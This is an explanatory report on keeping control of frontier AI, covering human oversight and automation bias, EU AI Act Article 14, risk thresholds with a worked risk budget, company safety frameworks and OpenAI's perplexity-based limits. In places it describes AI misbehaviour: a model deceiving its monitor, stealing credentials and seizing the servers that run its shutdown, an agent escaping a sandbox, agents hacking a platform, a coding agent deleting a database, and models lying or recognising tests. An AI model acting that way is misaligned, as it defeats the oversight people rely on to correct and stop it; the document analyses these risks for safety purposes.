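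| Automatic stop | 30 min | 0 | Under 1 min | About 30 min | 60 min | Yes |
| Authority granted in advance | 30 min | 10 min | 10 min | 50 min | 60 min | Yes |
| Narrower permissions | 30 min | 60 min | 10 min | 100 min | 24 hours | Yes |

With an automatic stop, the check itself freezes the storage system, and people decide afterwards whether to restart it. However, false alarms interrupt legitimate work, and somebody has to define in advance what should trigger the stop.

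With authority granted in advance, the engineer can shut down the storage system without finding a manager to ask. But the engineer must first understand the problem, so the decision still takes 10 minutes.

Narrower permissions change the other side of the inequality by giving staff more time to act. Suppose the agent cannot delete files and can only move them to a holding area, which keeps them for 24 hours. The staff are as slow as before, but they now have up to 24 hours to recover the files. Of the three changes, only this one still works if the check takes two hours to detect the problem.

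The condition has to hold in each incident, not just on average. With authority granted in advance, the company has 10 minutes to spare, but that margin disappears if detection takes 40 minutes instead of 30. In the Herzberg crash, almost all the available time had passed before the operator received the alert.

### How well do people supervise AI?

People who receive a warning in time may still make the wrong decision, a possibility the time condition leaves out. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often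 as they actually were.

The usual remedies for automation bias have a poor record. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. In others, explaining an algorithm's recommendations led people to put more trust even in incorrect recommendations.

People can also make the opposite mistake. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying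 on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either model. Those without AI advice tended to favour women, but those advised by the generic model discriminated against them. Even when a model clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants rejected much of the advice but were no more likely to reject the discriminatory advice, so a high rate of disagreement does not show that a human check is working.

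Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies require. Second, as a result, requiring a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and shifts the blame from the officials who chose it to the staff who operate it. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He proposes that before using any high-stakes algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval.

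Sterz and colleagues think human oversight should not be dismissed altogether, since operators have caught automated errors in some settings. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Most of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which are hard for anyone to check. An operator should find it easier to see that a command will delete a database.

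Data from coding agents suggest that people often miss this too. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long had to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reported an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably safe.

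A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

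The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring both checks would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have gone through. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Developers protecting their own code might well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the testers' lower stakes do not as easily explain the decline over a session.

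Letting users set the rules in advance is not an easy solution either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions step by step with people who wrote a permission policy beforehand. Among the first 94 participants, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than step-by-step approval. Step-by-step approval was also unreliable, since people approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. This matters for the storage example, where narrower permissions helped only because somebody had chosen good ones.

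People may not notice when they start supervising AI less closely. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe such lapses, but they had not necessarily recognised them at the time. Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

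People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety, but they show that users are reading the plans. Automatic checks could sensibly handle routine commands, with people asked about plans and irreversible steps. Anthropic made the classifier the default for many users in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

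### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for effective human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement.

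As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

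Most of this list matches Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The powers to override and stop a system give the overseer causal power, and the duties about understanding and interpretation support epistemic access. Little in the list concerns the overseer's intentions. Article 14 also sets no time limit, so a stop button that works in principle could still fail the time condition. A court might decide that such a button does not make oversight "effective", but the Act does not define that word.

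The AI Act's provision on automation bias looks weak given the evidence. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study discriminated despite a warning, and Green found that instructions to verify a system did not remove the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models in general. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its obligations already applied by November 2025, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. A company that builds a recruitment system on a frontier model may have to comply with Article 14 because recruitment is a high-risk use, but a developer that uses the same model as a coding agent in its own research usually would not have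 to.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

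## How much control is sufficient, and what risk threshold follows?

A stop button that has worked in time before may still fail, and Article 14 does not specify an acceptable failure rate. No developer can honestly promise that it will never fail. Apollo Research points out that this would require AI systems to run for their whole service lives without one dangerous malfunction, including kinds that nobody has thought of. No complex technology has met that standard. A developer would also have to show this in advance, because years without an accident do not rule out a future one. Solving alignment would not be enough either, since a system with the right aims can still malfunction.

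When control is not certain, it is sufficient only if the remaining risk of losing it is tolerable. How much risk is tolerable depends on how much people could lose, which varies enormously from one loss of control to another.

### Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control

Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that fit a definition of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the harm. Apollo rated these 12 on severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), then distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

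| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | A coding agent wipes a company's production database after an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take the systems offline |
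| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, permanent | Human extinction |

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Of the 12 scenarios, eight are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation, so Apollo's researchers conclude that the term "loss of control" should not cover small failures like the deleted database.

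The researchers used economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so each scenario has the same score on both scales. Their graph therefore cannot show the difference between a disaster that ends within a week and a less dramatic loss that can never be reversed. They also left out human disempowerment because its outcome is so uncertain. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes durable disempowerment in its list of existential outcomes, along with extinction and a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

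The strictest threshold should guard against irreversible loss of control, meaning any of those three outcomes, because people could not correct the system and try again afterwards. They also may not get a clear warning. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could recognise such a loss only once containment had become difficult or impossible.

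Bounded loss of control needs its own threshold, which can be looser because recovery is possible. It cannot be very loose, since Apollo Research warns that one degree of loss of control can lead to the next. For Deviations, ordinary incident reporting is probably enough, and the reports are useful evidence about the larger risks.

### What a risk threshold has to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

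A risk threshold can set a maximum likelihood for one level of severity or for several. For instance, a regulator might allow accidents that kill 10 people no more than once in 10,000 years, and accidents that kill 1,000 people no more than once in 10 million years. Regulators who limit deaths usually set maximum likelihoods for several levels.

The limit also needs to specify which scenarios count, over what period, where, and how directly the AI must cause the harm. US space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a company that applied the combined limit to each danger separately would have allowed about three times the permitted risk.

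Another choice is whether to limit the total risk or only the increase that AI causes. Cyberattacks happen even without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the increase. Developers already measure increases in risk, but against different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk could climb unnoticed with such baselines, because each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last. Loss of control to AI cannot happen without AI, so its threshold should limit the total risk.

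### The case for and against risk thresholds

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly address harm, whereas limits on a model's abilities may restrict a harmless ability or overlook a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare different dangers in the same units. Without them, it might unknowingly accept 100 times as much risk from autonomous agents as from biological weapons. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Because the threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can adopt better ones as they appear.

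The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers understand the systems poorly, and the relevant information is split between companies and governments. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a scenario into steps and asking separate assessors to estimate one step each, which makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

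Choosing the limit also requires value judgments, such as how much weight to give future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgments, without stating them, whenever they decide to release a model. This answers the objection that thresholds introduce uncomfortable choices, but it does not improve the estimates.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, in three steps:

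1. Define the level of risk that is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and make that the capability threshold.

Developers then test for the ability, which is easier to measure, just as dam operators watch the water level. Koessler and colleagues would also let developers use a risk estimate directly, as one of several considerations in a release decision. If the estimate were above the limit, the developer might have to notify its board or run more tests.

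This division of labour makes sense while estimates are poor, but a capability threshold can be no better than the risk model behind it. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was. A framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which is not a probability.

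### Principles for intolerable risks

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on risks that no developer should run. It recommends thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for reliable data could mean waiting until a disaster happens. Where data are scarce, it favors erring on the side of safety.

The threshold should leave a wide margin before the point of disaster. Raman and colleagues say that if self-replication is the red line for an autonomous model, the threshold must be several levels before it. Their table of recommendations is less strict, since it lists self-replication itself as a threshold.

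**The pessimistic end of a risk estimate should be within the limit.** If a developer estimates a risk at 2 in a million, with a plausible range from 1 to 8, and the limit is 5 in a million, the central estimate passes but the upper end does not. Raman and colleagues offer both tests as options, and recommend more research to narrow a range that overlaps the limit.

**Some risk thresholds should ignore a model's guardrails**, because users can often bypass them or remove them by further training. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

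The developer should bear the burden of proving that its model is safe, so that critics do not have to wait for a failure to show that it is unsafe.

Raman and colleagues also say that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, whereas Koessler and colleagues treat benefits as a reason to set a looser limit. Weighing benefits seems unavoidable for bounded losses of control, as it is with dams and aircraft. It is much harder to defend for irreversible losses, because many of the people who would lose everything gain little from the technology and never agreed to the trade-off.

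Neither set of proposals gives the number. Raman and colleagues give the example of a threshold at which autonomous AI research brings a "z% increase" in the likelihood of loss of control, but they leave z for others to fill in.

### How aviation and nuclear power chose their numbers

In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. European certification guidance for large aircraft explains this figure. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. This gave a target of one in 10 million for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

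In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between such limits, regulators commonly require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators chose such limits. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as driving. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per year on an individual's risk of death is so common.

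Industries and countries agree far less about the acceptable risk of disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. This 100,000-fold difference suggests that the limits depend at least as much on what a society will tolerate as on technical findings.

The nuclear industry had few disasters to count, unlike aviation with its record of crashes, so its engineers estimated a reactor's risk by analyzing how its parts could fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken components and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one fault,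 such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Engineers give each branch a probability and combine these probabilities.

AI therefore faces another obstacle besides the lack of past catastrophes. Fault trees require engineers to know most of the ways a system can fail and to have some idea how often each part fails. Nobody has that information for a frontier model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers train these models instead of specifying their workings by hand, so there is no complete blueprint to analyse.

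Estimates of AI risk are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there are no records of irreversible loss of control, and the purpose of the estimates is to keep it from ever happening.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, such as a rule that no single failure may cause a crash. Current AI models are opaque, which makes it very difficult to guarantee anything about their behaviour. Developers can be more confident about a model's surroundings, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection.

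### A worked risk budget

Every number in this example is illustrative. Suppose a society will tolerate a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of irreversible loss of control, from all frontier AI combined. If there are 20 frontier models and each gets an equal share, the limit for one model is:

**1/1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5 in 100,000,000 per year**

Dividing a total risk limit among models follows the approach of aviation regulators, who divided their target among 100 possible failures. The method remains valid even if several models share a flaw, because the chance that at least one model causes a disaster cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. However, if the number of models doubles, each model's share has to halve.

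The next step is to estimate the risk from one model. Suppose three things must all happen in a year for people to lose control of it permanently:

- the model makes a serious attempt to act against its limits (1 in 100);
- the developer's monitoring misses the attempt (1 in 100);
- nobody can stop the model afterwards (1 in 100).

Multiplying these gives 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000,000. That is 20 times the model's share, so this one model would use up the budget for all 20. Monitoring that catches 99% of attempts and a shutdown procedure that works 99% of the time are therefore not sufficient here. If the three chances are equal, each has to fall to about 1 in 270 to meet the limit.

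The third number in the calculation must be the chance of failing to stop a model that has already acted against its limits and escaped the monitoring. Developers can get this number wrong by testing the shutdown procedure under ordinary conditions, because a single cause can defeat both the monitoring and the shutdown. For example, a model that is able to deceive the monitor may also be able to steal an administrator's password, or the model may have taken over the servers that run both safeguards.

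If such a shared cause raises the third chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the risk becomes 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/2, or 50 in 1,000,000, which is 1,000 times the model's share. Even if the shared cause is present in only a tenth of the cases that the monitoring misses, the average chance of failing to stop the model is 5.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%), almost six times the original 1%.

| Shared cause | Chance that nobody can stop the model | Yearly risk from the model | Multiple of its share |
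|---|---|---|---|
| Never present | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Present in a tenth of missed attempts | 5.9% | 5.9 in 1,000,000 | 118 |
| Present in all missed attempts | 50% | 50 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their numbers as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". An AI model's abilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too. Accounting for every such link quickly becomes impractical, because a risk model with five numbers has 10 pairs that might be linked and one with 10 numbers has 45. This is a good reason to use few numbers in the calculation.

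*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* also uses three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. It divides them into 13 aspects that researchers can test. The factors may well be linked, since a more capable model should be better at evading monitoring.

The example covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out theft of a model's weights and the passive loss of control in which people gradually hand over more than they can supervise. Adding those routes could only increase the total risk. Jackson and colleagues see this as a general problem, because many current methods produce something like a lower bound on risk, but a threshold needs an upper bound.

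### Can anyone defend numbers like these?

Critics could object that the probabilities are invented. Nobody has measured how often a frontier model would seriously try to escape its limits, and ordinary testing can hardly establish chances as small as 5 in 100,000,000. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) doubts that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will work in a field as uncertain as frontier AI.

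*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) replies that aviation and nuclear power took decades to refine their methods. It presents its own estimates as a first step and warns against using them for decisions without further validation. The history of those industries is a reason to start estimating, but it is not evidence that any particular early estimate is accurate.

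Using ranges in the calculation would better reflect the developer's uncertainty. If each of the three chances in the example could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the model's yearly risk is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000, which is between a fiftieth of the model's share and 20,000 times that share. The model fails if it is judged by the upper end of this range. All three chances are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless the errors have a common source, but the developer's uncertainty is still large.

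Ranges also help avoid false precision, where a number looks more exact than the evidence allows. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty, and Jackson and colleagues warn that more detailed risk models can make this worse when data are limited. They suggest building several models on different assumptions and comparing the results. Even if the estimates of total risk differ, the same safeguard may reduce it most in every model.

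One such conclusion from the worked example is that moving the shutdown procedure out of the AI model's reach cuts the risk 50-fold, from 50 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, when a shared cause is always present. The reduction is 50-fold whatever the first two probabilities are, as long as the move doesn't change them. It does depend on the estimated probability of a failed shutdown, which is 1 in 2 before the move and 1 in 100 after, but a developer can at least investigate those estimates by simulating an attack on the shutdown procedure.

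Severity is a harder problem, because nobody can put a convincing figure on the permanent loss of humanity's future. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero is too high, which would rule out building any frontier model. The worked budget avoids this problem by defining the event and limiting only its likelihood.

That leaves open how low the limit should be, and 1 in 1,000,000 a year is less cautious than it sounds. For the extinction of about 8 billion people, it means an average of 8,000 deaths a year, not counting anyone not yet born. Over a century, the chance of extinction adds up to about 1 in 10,000. Regulators usually apply the figure of 1 in 1,000,000 to the death of one person, and it is not obvious that the same figure is acceptable for human extinction.

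A safety margin can allow for some of what the estimate misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to cover changes such as a model gaining abilities after its assessment or someone disabling a safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. In the worked example, a tenfold margin would lower the target for each model to 5 in a billion. Any margin is a guess, though, and a tenfold one would not make up for a shared cause that multiplies the risk by 50.

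Sometimes a developer will be unable to give an upper bound on the risk that independent experts would accept. Koessler and colleagues would not rely on a risk threshold alone while estimates are unreliable. This is reasonable for repairable harms, because people can learn from a mistake and adjust the limit. For irreversible loss of control, putting the burden of proof on the developer leads to a stricter rule that the developer must halt if it cannot bound the risk.

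This rule applies to a particular use of a model, so a developer that cannot defend a bound on the risk can narrow the use until it can. It might run fewer copies, remove internet access, or keep the model away from the systems that monitor it. This partly answers the objection that the rule would stop nearly all frontier development, since nobody can currently bound the risk of a highly capable agent with broad access to the outside world. The restrictions would reduce the model's economic value, and they might not be enough for the most capable models. If they were not enough, the developer would have to wait for better evidence or safeguards, however large the expected benefits.

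## What can developers measure in place of the risk itself?

A developer that cannot defensibly estimate the chance of losing control has to use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the risk. The water level at a dam is a good proxy because engineers know how high the dam is. AI developers use three main kinds of proxy: tests of a dangerous ability, tests of how a model behaves, and measures of general ability not tied to a particular danger. The main difficulty with all three is knowing what reading is too high.

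### From a test score to a risk

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran automated tests of its capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model stayed below the "indicative thresholds" for what the company calls High capability in all three areas.

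Several things have to be true before a result like that supports the conclusion that a model is safe to release:

1. The score reflects what the model can do. The score will be too low if the testers prompt the model badly or if the model holds back.
2. The tests cover the abilities that matter, including any that nobody has thought to test.
3. The threshold is in the right place, so that existing safeguards are good enough for every model below it.
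4. Nothing important changes after the test, such as the tools people give the model or the training it has had.

OpenAI examined the fourth assumption. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so the company did the same, using its own training methods to raise the model's biological and cyber abilities as high as it could. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in either area. The exercise did not cover self-improvement, the one of the three areas most closely connected to loss of control.

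The third assumption is the hardest to check. A developer can repeat a test or write a better one, but no experiment shows that a model just below the threshold is safe enough. The developer has to use a risk model to judge that, with the weaknesses already described.

### Loss-of-control thresholds in company frameworks

Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that state what the company will do when a model reaches each threshold. They revise these frameworks often. The table compares the threshold most relevant to loss of control in each framework, using versions from 2025.

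| Developer and date | What the developer assesses | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model's awareness of its own situation and its ability to get round basic oversight | Without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, with other measures once that stops working |
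| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Automation of AI research | The model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Stronger security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
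| xAI, August 2025 | Dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK | The model lies in at least half of the test cases | The model fails the company's condition for deployment |

Anthropic has since moved away from this structure. In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, it dropped the promise to hold a model back regardless of what competitors did, and it relies more on regularly published risk reports.

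Of these four thresholds, only Google DeepMind's mentions human control. OpenAI and Anthropic measured research ability instead. This makes some sense, because a model that can do AI research could help build its successors faster than people can check them. But research ability is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to control. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face in 2026 did not need to be good at research, and a model that excels at research may be easy to stop if it runs on an isolated computer.

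No trigger in the table includes a likelihood of harm, so none is a risk threshold in the strict sense. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest, because "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the company. That wording also lets the company decide what counts as ruling something out.

### What does a dishonesty score say about control?

MASK, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, measures lying separately from being wrong. A tester first asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. The tester then asks about the same matter while giving the model a reason to lie, for example by telling the model to act as a company's publicist. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model has lied.

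Honesty matters for control because an engineer who supervises agents mostly through the agents' own reports needs those reports to be true. But the score has serious problems as a threshold for loss of control.

The benchmark's threshold is too lenient. A model that lies in 49 of 100 test cases passes, and nobody would keep a shutdown procedure that failed that often. Much of the pressure to lie also comes from the instructions. A model that lies because its operator told it to is under that operator's control, so a model may score worse for obeying its instructions than for ignoring them. Finally, a perfectly truthful agent could do a great deal of damage while describing every step, and the benchmark, which consists of conversations, does not test whether a model would disable a monitor or whether anyone could stop it.

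### When a threshold came near

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its 2025 framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to succeed once. A hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since a better prompt or another week of work might have succeeded. This hardly matters far below a threshold, where the model fails at much easier tasks too. Near the threshold, a framework has to specify whether developers must stop only once testers have demonstrated the ability, or as soon as nobody can rule it out. The first rule lets developers continue while the question is unresolved. The second makes them stop earlier, sometimes when the model lacks the ability, but it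 is the better rule for harm that people can't reverse.

The best-known halt of that summer came in September, after an AI agent got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for training. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

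On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, with limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability.

The proposal has two principles. First, there should be limits on how far AI may exceed people, and these limits should evolve. Constantin reports that they could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each successive threshold. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

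Limiting the gap matters because alignment alone may not keep humans in control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the central claim that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. The electricity agent described at the start is an example of an aligned but uncontrolled system.

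In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair as the proposal stands. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be or who would check or enforce it, and no developer would have to stop at a limit without a number. The second principle still has some content, because it would require developers to show that their safeguards work before going further, whereas today critics usually have to show that the safeguards don't work.

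### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested yardstick for these limits is perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier.

The first and longest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. To measure how well it has learned, researchers show it text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign, and average the results to get the pretraining loss. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A lower loss or perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

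Suppose the unseen text is a line of code, "return total / count", which has four tokens, and two models predict it:

| Token that came next | Probability from model A | Loss for A | Probability from model B | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| count | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Average loss** | | **1.04** | | **0.69** |
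| **Perplexity** | | **2.83** | | **2.00** |

Model B is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time, and Model A as if it were choosing among nearly three.

OpenAI's real figures fall in a similar range. Its loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. But probabilities multiply along a text, so over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct sequence a probability about 10 billion times higher than a model with a loss of 0.99.

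### Pachocki's case for it

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mostly from this one process, and that the many other techniques in modern AI mainly make use of it. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a computer can store predictable text in less space. To compress a wide range of text very well, a model has to learn the regularities behind it, such as how programs and proofs work.

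If that is right, measuring perplexity reduces the need to assume that tests cover every ability that matters. A test for cyberattacks can only detect an ability that somebody thought of. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress in compression, so a limit on perplexity would hold back unforeseen abilities too. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model.

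Loss has some practical advantages over the alternatives. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

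*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training*, a post by Davidmanheim (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Pachocki's most specific prediction, which concerns a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Model B falls in this range. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear there, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

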